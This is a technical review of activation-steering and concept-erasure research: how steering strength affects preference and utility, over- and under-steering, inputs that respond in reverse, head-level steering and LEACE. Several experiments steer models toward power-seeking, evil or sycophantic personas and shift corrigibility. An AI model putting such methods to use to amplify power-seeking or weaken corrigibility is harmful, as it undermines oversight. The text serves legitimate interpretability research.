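Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. They used a multiplier to scale steering vectors and two kinds of fine-tuning up and down, and all of them gave similar curves. Preference rises almost linearly at small strengths, then bends and flattens out. Utility is highest near zero strength, falls on both sides and eventually levels off.

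### The validity-decay formula

To explain these shapes, Xu and colleagues assume that the activations a model produces on familiar inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers can only interpret activations reliably if they are close to it. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the surface. They describe how well the later layers still cope with a quantity called validity:

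D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−k)

Validity is 1 at the strength α₀, where the line meets the surface. L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops much, and k sets how steeply it drops after that. All three can take different values for positive and negative α. The two log-odds are then

preference = (gα + b)·D(α) + c

utility = u·D(α) + c′

where g is the preference gained per unit of strength, and b, c, u and c′ are constants. Steering has a direct effect on preference, through gα, but affects utility only through the loss of validity.

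The curves below use α₀ = 0, L = 25, k = 1, g = 1 and u = 4, with the other constants set to zero.

| α | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.24 |

Preference is close to gα up to a strength of about α = 2. It peaks at α = 5, by which point utility has halved. Increasing α further reduces both preference and utility.

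### Beliefs and the near-linear region

The straight part of the preference curve has its own theory. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath", and updated it by Bayes' rule. On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule is addition: the final log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. In their account steering changes the prior, and examples in the prompt supply evidence. In simplified form,

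log-odds of the concept = b + aα + cN^τ

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting belief, and a and c measure how much steering and examples count. The exponent τ is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

Behaviour can change suddenly even when log-odds rise linearly with strength. Suppose a = 1 and the belief's log-odds start at −6, a probability of 0.2%. An intervention of strength α = 2 raises them to −4, or 1.8%, which would be hard to notice. If examples in the prompt have already brought the log-odds to −1, the same intervention raises the probability from 27% to 73%. This is another reason why one strength can seem too weak on some prompts and too strong on others.

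Bigelow and colleagues tested the account on five persona datasets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions each, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B at some steering strengths and predicted its answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence because the predicted strengths weren't used in the fit, but most of them would have fallen between fitted ones, so the test mainly measured interpolation. The formula has no term for validity, so it can't describe what happens when the model stops answering properly. Xu and colleagues' preference formula reduces to this one when D is 1 and the prompt stays fixed.

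### What a good fit shows

The formulas of Xu and colleagues closely matched the measured curves across two models, three datasets and seven ways of building the intervention. R², the share of variation a curve accounts for, was above 0.95 for most of the preference fits and never below 0.83, and it was at least 0.96 for all the utility fits. So the response to strength is smooth, and a short formula can summarise it. Someone who has measured the response at a few strengths can probably estimate it at the strengths in between.

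The fits are much weaker evidence for the explanation behind the formula. The preference formula has nine free constants, counting both sides of zero. Preference eventually falls back towards c if k is above ½, levels off if k is exactly ½, and keeps rising if k is below ½, so the formula will fit most smooth curves. Xu and colleagues also inferred validity from the same curves that validity was meant to explain, and did not measure how far any activation was from the surface.

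Ordinary normalisation also leads to the same formula. Steering adds αs to an activation of length r with concept score c₀, and normalisation divides the sum by its new length. If a log-odds is a linear function of the result, it follows the preference formula exactly, with α₀ = −c₀r, L = r²(1 − c₀²) and k = ½. For the activation of length 10 in the earlier example, α₀ is −1 and L is 99. A quantity that the steering direction doesn't directly affect follows the utility formula, because normalisation shrinks everything else as the component along s grows. This derivation is incomplete because it leaves out the later layers. But it doesn't require a surface, and a high R² isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

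The constants also transfer unevenly to new data. Xu and colleagues fitted curves on training questions and used them unchanged to predict the response on test questions. For steering vectors, the average R² for preference was between 0.53 and 0.88, depending on the model and the method. The difference-of-means vector in Gemma had an R² of 0.99 on power-seeking but −0.14 on psychopathy, where a flat line at the average would have predicted better. For the fine-tuned weights on AxBench, R² went as low as −12. Utility curves for steering vectors usually transferred well, with one exception where R² was 0.37. When Xu and colleagues refitted the constants on the test questions, the fits were mostly good again. This mainly shows that the formula is flexible, though they take it as confirmation of the theory. Some of the poor transfer may be noise, because AxBench left only eight test questions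 per concept.

Pinto had the same difficulty with ordinary S-curves. The estimated shift between chat and agent varied by up to a factor of three depending on which family of S-curve he fitted, although its direction stayed the same. In one OLMo 2 7B experiment, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43 as its output became incoherent. The S-curve was fitted mainly to this drop, which put the midpoint at 37. The resulting shift of +20.4 was the largest positive shift in the study, whereas using the point where the response first crossed one half gave −3.6. Pinto excluded the result.

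The range of strengths tested also matters. *Look Before You Steer* used the same set of coefficients throughout, but at a late layer of a nine-billion-parameter model, most features needed a larger coefficient than any in the set. The measured curves for those features therefore stopped before the effect appeared.

### Does steering always make a model worse?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". In their simplified model this is true at every strength, because the unsteered probabilities are exactly right and any change to them raises the average loss. Real models come close to this on web text, judging by the U-shaped curves. In their experiments, steering towards evil also lowered MMLU scores.

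The claim is about an average over all the training data, but people usually steer for something narrower. In the three-token example, suppose "nice" is always the right answer on the task someone wants to improve. The loss on that task falls from 1.61 to 1.04 at α = 1, then rises to 1.56 at α = 2 and 2.40 at α = 3, while the average loss rises throughout. Moderate steering can therefore improve a chosen task while making the model worse overall, as happened in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments at a target score of 0.3.

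The assumption that training leaves a model at its best can also fail. Xu and colleagues found that a small push in one direction or the other slightly raised utility on some questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tracked cross-entropy while steering Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty and compassion. With uniform steering, cross-entropy rose further at higher coefficients. With two methods that make more controlled changes, it fell as the coefficient rose in the compassion experiment, though it stayed well above that of the aligned baseline.

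Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly tested how steering affects reasoning in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. At each token, their method finds the model's current best guess at several upper layers, calculates which small change to the activation would make the model more confident in that guess, and moves the activation a distance α in that direction. They compared accuracy with and without steering on two sets of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA).

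| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9% → 54.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 34.2% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 70.7% | 79.9% → 81.0% | 54.7% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.4% → 85.3% | 72.5% → 75.6% | 91.5% → 91.7% | 75.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5% → 86.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 94.5% → 95.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% |

Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K rose as the steering strength α increased from zero, but was falling again by α = 0.5. The gains were largest for low-confidence answers, with accuracy rising by 14.4 points among the 5% of Llama's answers with the lowest confidence, compared with 2.6 points overall. Steering towards confidence is less useful when a wrong answer already has high confidence, and can reinforce the error.

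No single row of the table is conclusive. For the two smaller models, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 6 points either side, which is wider than most of the gains. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset using validation questions, and three of the four test sets are validation or development sets. If the questions overlapped, picking the best of several strengths would have inflated the results. The strongest evidence of a gain comes from five repeated runs of Llama on CommonsenseQA with random sampling, where steering raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points at each of four temperatures, well beyond the variation between runs. Accuracy did not fall in any of the table's sixteen comparisons, which would be surprising if steering only did harm.

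These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about a fixed vector and cross-entropy on general text. Liu and colleagues recompute the direction for every token and report accuracy on four benchmarks. Their steering may well have made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

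## How interventions fail when they are too weak or too strong

A response curve averages over many inputs, so a strength that looks right on the curve can be too small for one prompt and too large for another. Under-steering means pushing along a usable direction too weakly to produce the intended behaviour. Over-steering means pushing hard enough to damage coherence, relevance or unrelated abilities. Braun says the push must overcome what the model would otherwise have done while keeping the activation where later layers can still process it.

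### Failures that look like a bad strength

Both definitions assume that the vector works at some strength. Several other problems look similar, but no choice of α fixes them. The vector may not point towards the concept. On some inputs it has the reverse effect, so a larger α moves the output further from the target. A vector can also promote a second concept along with the intended one, as the "optimistic" vector of Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with "religious".

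| Problem | What happens as α rises from zero | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Under-steering | The behaviour becomes likelier, then appears in text that still reads well | A larger α |
| Wrong direction | The text breaks down before the behaviour appears | Another vector |
| Reversed response | The behaviour becomes less likely on that input | Another vector, or leaving that input alone |
| Over-steering | The behaviour appears, then the text breaks down | A smaller α |
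| Entangled side effect | An unwanted change grows alongside the behaviour | A vector without the second concept |

Over-steering and entangled side effects are the hardest failures to tell apart. In the simplified model of the previous section, halving a small α halves the intended effect but cuts the general damage to about a quarter. An entangled side effect shrinks only in proportion to the intended effect, so if the ratio between them is the same at every strength, the problem is probably the vector.

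### Why a push can leave the text unchanged

An intervention can make a token much more likely without noticeably changing the output, even if the token wasn't rare to begin with. If the model always picks the likeliest token, raising the probability of the intended answer from 5% to 38% doesn't change the output as long as another token is still likelier. With random sampling, the intended answer would appear about 8 times in 20 instead of once, but someone who reads one response per prompt could easily miss the difference.

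Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided this problem by measuring logits. For two-choice questions, they calculated the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the line's slope steerability, and it measures how much the logit difference changes per unit of strength.

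With only two possible answers, the logit difference is the log-odds of the behaviour. If it starts at b and rises by a positive amount a for each unit of α, the intended answer becomes more likely than the other when α passes −b/a. The four invented questions below all use the same vector. Questions A and B have the log-odds from the earlier example about beliefs, while C and D have different slopes.

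| Question | Starting log-odds b | Slope a | Probability at α = 0 | Probability at α = 2 | α at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 1 |
| B | −6 | 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 6 |
| C | −3 | 0.3 | 5% | 8% | 10 |
| D | −1 | −0.5 | 27% | 12% | Never |

At α = 2, only the answer to question A changes. The vector has just as strong an effect on question B, but B starts much further from the point where its answer would change. The vector has little effect on question C. Someone who looks only at the answers would conclude that the vector failed on B, C and D alike, but D needs a different remedy from B and C. If the text starts to break down at α = 5, no acceptable strength works for B or C either.

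Whether steering works on a given input may also depend on how well the vector matches the prompt. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, compared each steering vector with a vector for the concept in the prompt. When the two had low cosine similarity, many vector-prompt pairs failed to shift the logits in the intended direction. They also warn that a fixed strength can fall outside the range in which steering works well, and that some strengths make the output drift in meaning or shift opposite to the intended direction.

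### Inputs that respond in reverse

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets of model behaviours, such as power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning their slope was negative. Many behaviours had a typical slope near zero, so the vector had little effect on them at any strength in the range. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other.

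The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that "Yes" and "No" (or "A" and "B") each stood for the behaviour equally often. Steering still worked better when one of the two answers stood for the behaviour, and that answer differed between datasets. Suppose α = 1 shifts the logit difference by 2.5 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and by −0.5 when "No" does. The average shift is 1, but steering moves the model away from the behaviour on half the questions. Doubling α gives shifts of 5 and −1, which raises the average but makes the reversals worse.

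Braun repeated the experiment on 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, using an α of 1, 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each dataset. Steering had the reverse of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The average effect was positive for all seven, but 29% to 43% of the questions still showed a reversed effect, depending on the prompt type. A workshop version of the study, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that no prompt type clearly outperformed the others.

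A reversal rate of 50% can mean that a vector has no consistent effect, because Braun counts any drop in the logit difference as a reversal, however small. In some datasets, though, noise around zero does not fully explain the reversals. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of inputs in these datasets, one with negative slopes.

A question that responds in reverse to one vector may respond as intended to another vector for the same behaviour. The seven prompt types gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions, with pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Datasets that were easy to steer with one vector were mostly easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. For individual questions, the correlations were much weaker, and some pairs of prompt types had negative ones.

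Braun attributes the unreliability to inconsistent directions rather than to a badly chosen strength. The steering vector is the average of the activation differences from the training pairs, one per pair. The lengths of these differences clustered around their mean about as tightly for behaviours that steered badly as for those that steered well, so Braun reasons that a single strength should suit most inputs. The directions of the differences agreed much less for the behaviours that steered badly. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

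The evidence about direction is convincing, though limited to correlations from one older model on multiple-choice questions. The case for ruling out strength is weaker. Cancellation shortens the steering vector, so an α of 1 gives a smaller push in the very datasets where steering works worst, and under-steering may explain some of those datasets' small average effects. The length of a training difference is also not the same as the strength required for a question, which depends on the question's starting log-odds and slope. Strength does not explain the reversals, though, because a stronger push along the same direction would normally make them larger.

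### The cylindrical hypothesis

Braun's measures help predict which behaviours can be steered well, but not how steering will affect the response to a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues argue that part of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Their cylindrical representation hypothesis still assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, but not that independent concepts can all lie at right angles to each other. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a model presumably has to represent more concepts than that.

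Take one prompt and one target concept. Let r be the activation behind the model's ordinary response, and r_c the activation behind a fluent response that shows the concept. The difference vector r_c − r is the ideal route for this prompt, and it forms the axis of the cylinder. A real steering vector v is an average over other prompts, so it deviates from the axis:

v = v_axis + v_plane + ε

The axis part moves the activation towards the fluent response. The plane part is at right angles to the axis and can point in any direction around it. Under the hypothesis, the remainder ε is unimportant. The target concept appears at a lower strength in sectors of the plane where it outweighs competing concepts. Where those concepts dominate, it appears only at a higher strength or not at all. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have different effects on the same prompt.

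The unpredictability comes from having more concepts than dimensions. For example, if activations have two dimensions and three concept directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference vector of (3, 4) could be three units of the first concept plus four of the second, or five units of the third alone. Different deviations are helpful or harmful for each mixture, but both give the same difference vector. Gao and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove that nobody can reliably determine the sector from the steering vector and the difference vector.

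The proof covers only those two vectors. The model's response depends on the whole activation and on the weights of the later layers, so a predictor that uses more information, or a trial run on the prompt, could do better. The proof shows that ambiguous mixtures are possible, but not how common they are. It applies to an idealised space in which every point corresponds to one output, and the residual stream only approximates such a space.

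To test the hypothesis, Gao and colleagues steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 concepts from the AxBench benchmark, covering text, code and mathematics. A larger Llama model labelled each output as normal, as showing the concept, or as corrupted. On a sample of 102 outputs, 94% of its labels matched those of a human annotator.

The most relevant test compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the difference vector predicted the response, prompts with similar difference vectors should start to show the concept at similar steering strengths. For Gemma at layer 9, the correlation between the similarity of two prompts' vectors and the gap between their onset strengths was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this, but a noisy measurement would give the same result. Each output had at most 32 tokens and received a single label, and an error in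 either onset strength pulls the correlation towards zero.

In another test, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis. The concept and the corrupted text then both appeared only at higher strengths, as the hypothesis predicts. But removing part of the vector also shortens it, which would raise the strength needed for both even if the hypothesis were false. Comparing vectors of equal length would have been more informative.

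Detailed maps of single prompts show that a stronger push can make the concept appear in some bad sectors and disappear from others. The sectors stayed in roughly the same places as the push along the axis grew, but they moved when the concept changed from C++ syntax to HTML attributes on the same prompt. In one case, a large enough push produced the concept at every angle, so the late response in the bad sector was ordinary under-steering. In another, the concept appeared in both good and bad sectors at step 6 along the axis, but it had disappeared from the bad one by step 10.

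### Fifty behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of over-steering, because a single answer letter can't ramble or become incoherent. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also known as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) tested written answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They built vectors for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as pirates and Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

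As the coefficient increased, the trait score rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A low trait score can therefore mean that the coefficient is too small or far too large, and low coherence indicates the latter. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

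Across all steered answers, coherence averaged 49.3 and relevance 44.0, compared with roughly 88 and 80 when Bas and Novak prompted for the behaviour instead. These averages presumably include trials with coefficients that nobody would choose, so they make well-tuned steering look more damaging than it is. The study is also inconsistent about which behaviours respond best. Its description of the coefficient sweep ranks personas and formatting above personality traits, but its average trait scores are 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas. Public figures come last in both, with an average of 51.4.

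Bas and Novak hoped to predict success from how far apart the positive and negative examples were. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the trait score was −0.045, so it gave no help in choosing a coefficient. Braun, by contrast, found that separation does predict steerability. The two studies measured different things. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and divided the gap between the two means by the spread within each group:

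d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a d′ of 1, and a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, so the raw gap ranks these two cases in the wrong order. Bas and Novak describe their measure in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores between the training examples, and neither accounts for the spread. They also correlated it with the final trait score instead of the change that steering caused. Their null result is a good reason to distrust the length of a vector as a guide, but it doesn't contradict Braun's finding.

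Bas and Novak found that with more training examples, they could use larger coefficients before quality collapsed, which they illustrate with a vegan persona. They also found that the difference between the positive and negative averages shrank as they added examples. Both results would follow if noise averages out. Suppose the true concept vector has length 3 and each training pair adds random noise of length 12 at right angles to it. With 10 pairs, the average contains noise of length 12/√10 ≈ 3.8, which is longer than the concept vector. With 100 pairs, the noise falls to 1.2. The same α then pushes just as far towards the concept but less than a third as far in irrelevant directions, so a coefficient that was too large with 10 pairs may work with 100.

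### Damage that standard tests miss

Steering often starts to damage text at a smaller strength in one direction than in the other. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). For all six personas in both models, coherence collapsed at smaller strengths and more steeply when they amplified the persona than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to suppression moving the model back towards the way it usually writes, while amplification moves it into states it is rarely in. Suppression also damaged the text when it was too strong.

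GPT-4.1-mini scored coherence and was instructed to mark texts down for invented facts and confusion, so a lower score for the hallucinating persona is partly a sign that steering worked. This can't explain the lower scores for the other personas, and humour or passion shouldn't in themselves make a text incoherent.

The usual tests gave little warning of the collapse. Except with the hallucinating persona, scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. This is probably because MMLU needs only a short multiple-choice answer, so errors have no time to build up. Perplexity, here a measure of how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, rose about equally in both directions in Qwen, although coherence didn't change equally. It followed coherence more closely in Llama. Text can be easy to predict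 and still be confused or repetitive. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only after coherence had collapsed.

Someone who raises α until MMLU drops would therefore steer much too strongly with these vectors. A benchmark can still be worth running, because other kinds of steering do lower benchmark scores, as the attention experiments below show. But limiting the loss of quality in written answers requires measuring the quality of those answers, and amplification and suppression need separate limits.

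### Steering three heads instead of the whole stream

Izawa and colleagues suspected that part of the damage came from adding the vector to the residual stream. The stream carries all the information the model is processing, so a vector built there picks up content unrelated to the persona. They therefore looked for where the persona first enters the stream. The persona's direction changed gradually through the early layers, shifted abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed stable. Within that layer, the same three heads contributed most to all six personas. Switching off such heads in Qwen sharply reduced the persona without lowering coherence or MMLU scores.

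They then compared steering at several places in the model by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Steering only the three heads scored highest in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. When they steered Qwen to be humorous, the score was 60.7 with the three heads, 29.6 in the residual stream just after the attention step, and 17.8 after the feed-forward step. They tested a range of strengths at every place, so one badly chosen α can't explain the gap.

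The three exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening the harmful personas. In those cases, steering the residual stream after the attention step worked better than steering the heads, with a score of 56.3 against 38.5 for hallucination. Amplifying harmful personas this way also sometimes did less harm to MMLU and IFEval scores. Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, so steering three heads may not be enough in larger models.

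### Attention drawn away from the prompt

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, propose a specific way in which steering damages unrelated abilities. Each attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it can look at. The score for token j is

s_j = q·k_j / √d

where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each token. Luo and colleagues study steering that adds αr to the query. This changes each score by α(r·k_j)/√d. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the weights unchanged, so what matters is how much more the push raises some scores than others.

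On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Suppose one focus token scores 5.3 points above each of 50 tail tokens, which gives it 80% of the attention. If each unit of strength α narrows the gap by one point, the focus token's share falls to 60% at α = 1, 35% at α = 2 and 17% at α = 3. Luo and colleagues found that large losses of attention to the focus tokens became steadily more frequent as α rose.

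In one of their examples, they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and gave it a mathematics problem that stated the price of a pizza. The model's output was fluent, but it incorrectly stated that the problem didn't give the price.

Preventing every change in attention is not a solution, because steering the query works by changing attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the main directions in which keys differ, most of the steering effect went too. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the part of the vector that moves attention from focus tokens to tail tokens:

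1. Run the unsteered model on a sample of ordinary tasks and find the focus and tail tokens for each head.
2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys, and find the few directions U that account for 90% of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, so that r becomes r − UUᵀr.
4. Do this in the 20% of heads where the vector disturbs the balance between focus and tail most, and leave the vector unchanged in the others.

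The table compares SKOP with ordinary query steering in Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge scored the behaviours in the first three rows from 1 to 4, and the other rows give percentages.

| | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
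| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

Luo and colleagues summarise this as keeping over 95% of the steering effect with a loss of utility under 10%. The average loss across the four ability tests is about 7% with SKOP and 55% with ordinary query steering. The summary slightly overstates SKOP's performance. The 95% figure compares raw scores, but SKOP kept 94% of the effect on power-seeking when the effect is measured as the gain over the unsteered model. The utility figure is an average, and the loss on GSM8K was 11%.

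The baseline was also aggressive, because Luo and colleagues chose each strength to maximise the steered behaviour, with no limit on damage, and applied the vectors in every layer and head. More cautious settings would have made ordinary steering less damaging. But SKOP also preserved abilities much better than ordinary query steering across a range of strengths. When the target was wealth-seeking or corrigibility, ordinary query steering brought abilities close to zero at the highest strengths tested. In a further test on the heads most at risk, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced most of the steering effect, and the part it removes caused most of the damage.

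### How much of the damage is due to strength

Some of the damage that people attribute to a large α comes from the steering vector itself or where it is applied. At a given strength, the harm depends on how much noise the vector contains, which heads receive it and whether it pulls attention away from the prompt. If a model's output becomes incoherent before the intended behaviour appears, a less noisy vector or a narrower site may create a range of usable strengths that a finer search over α alone would not find.

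It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary steering of the residual stream, which changes queries, keys, values and the feed-forward steps together. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Choosing where to intervene doesn't make strength irrelevant, since even SKOP lowered the model's GSM8K score by more than eight points.

Changing the steering strength doesn't always fix a poor result, and long prompts show this most clearly. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its responses in quotation marks while it looked up facts hidden in a long text. With ordinary query steering, the share of responses in quotation marks fell from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens of context to 36.4% at 16,000. Accuracy at finding the facts fell from 99.5% to 72.6%, while the unsteered model was still 97.8% accurate. At 16,000 tokens, the steering was too weak for the format and too strong for the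 task, so changing α would probably have improved one and worsened the other. SKOP did better on both at that length, using quotation marks in 71.6% of responses and finding the facts with 88.2% accuracy.

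## How completely to erase a concept from representations

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them, whereas steering changes them to alter the model's text. An employer might erase gender from a language model's representations before using them to screen applications, and a researcher might erase grammatical information to find out how much a model depends on it. The usual test is to train a new probe on the activations after erasure and compare it with a guess that ignores them. The right strength depends on how much a probe can still recover and on what other information the erasure removes.

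### Linear and nonlinear guardedness

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that representations linearly guard a concept if no linear probe can predict it with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy normally used to train probes. They prove that it holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. If the concept is gender, the average activation over texts about women must equal the average over texts about men.

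With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, the probe can therefore do no better than always guessing its prediction at that mean. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the constant guess lowers the loss.

The definition concerns loss, not accuracy, so a representation can satisfy it while a linear classifier still predicts the concept accurately. Suppose one class always has the value 5, while an equally common class has the value 4 nine times in ten and 14 otherwise. Both means are 5, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns to make the same prediction for every input. Yet a threshold at 4.5 classifies 95% of cases correctly.

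Nonlinear guardedness is much stricter because it requires that no probe, linear or nonlinear, beat guessing. The whole distribution of activations must therefore be the same for every class. For example, if one class is split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both means are (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. But a nonlinear probe can still identify the class every time by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives 1 for the first class and −1 for the second.

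### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Let m be the overall mean activation and d the difference between two class means. The edit

h ← h − (w·(h − m))d

removes the difference for any reading direction w with w·d = 1. LEACE uses the w that changes the activations least on average:

w = Σ⁻¹d / (d·Σ⁻¹d)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The matrix accounts for other content that varies along with the concept.

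Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept (+1 or −1) plus an unrelated quantity u, which has mean 0 and variance 4, and the second number is u alone. The class means differ only in the first number, so directional ablation sets that number to zero, which also removes the u in it. The average squared change is 5. LEACE subtracts the second number from the first to get the concept's exact value, then removes only that value from the first number. The average squared change is 1, and u remains in both numbers.

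Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is the smallest under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product. For a concept with k classes, the edit removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

### Removal from the origin and about the mean

The formula measures each activation from m, whereas directional ablation as usually written measures it from zero. If two equally common classes have means of 4 and 6 along the concept direction, the overall mean is 5. Removing a share β of the component moves the class means as follows.

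| Share removed β | From the origin | About the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 3 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 | −4 and −6 | 6 and 4 |

At β = 1 both methods make the classes equal, so a new probe can't separate them. But removal from the origin sends every activation to 0, where the model's activations rarely are, while removal about the mean puts them in the middle of their normal range. If every activation sits at its class mean, the average squared change is 26 from the origin and 1 about the mean. This difference doesn't matter if the activations are only used to train probes, but it can matter a great deal if the model has to keep computing with them.

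Doubling the removal about the mean, from β = 1 to β = 2, swaps the two classes. A newly trained probe can then recover the concept as easily as before the erasure, so raising β above 1 undoes the erasure.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time, since each erasure changes what the next layer receives. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.90. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. SAL erases relative to the origin and also ignores correlations between features, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its extra damage comes from using the origin.

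### Removing one probe direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, sets the strength of erasure by the number of rounds it runs. Each round trains a linear probe for the concept on the current activations, then removes the probe's direction from them. The rounds continue until a new probe does no better than chance.

In the example with u, the first probe's direction is (1, −1). Removing it leaves the class means about 1.4 apart, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and erases u along with the concept. The direction that best separates two classes generally isn't the difference between their means, which may be why Li and colleagues' second truthfulness probe still did better than chance.

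Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from the activations of BERT, a language model. Over 20 rounds, INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. A probe could still predict the tags from the INLP-edited activations better than by always guessing the most common tag.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trained small neural networks as probes after applying LEACE, a linear erasure method, to 13 language models. Averaged over sycophancy, gender and safety, the probes were 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. LEACE was enough to erase sycophancy, so its failure on gender and safety was larger than the average suggests.

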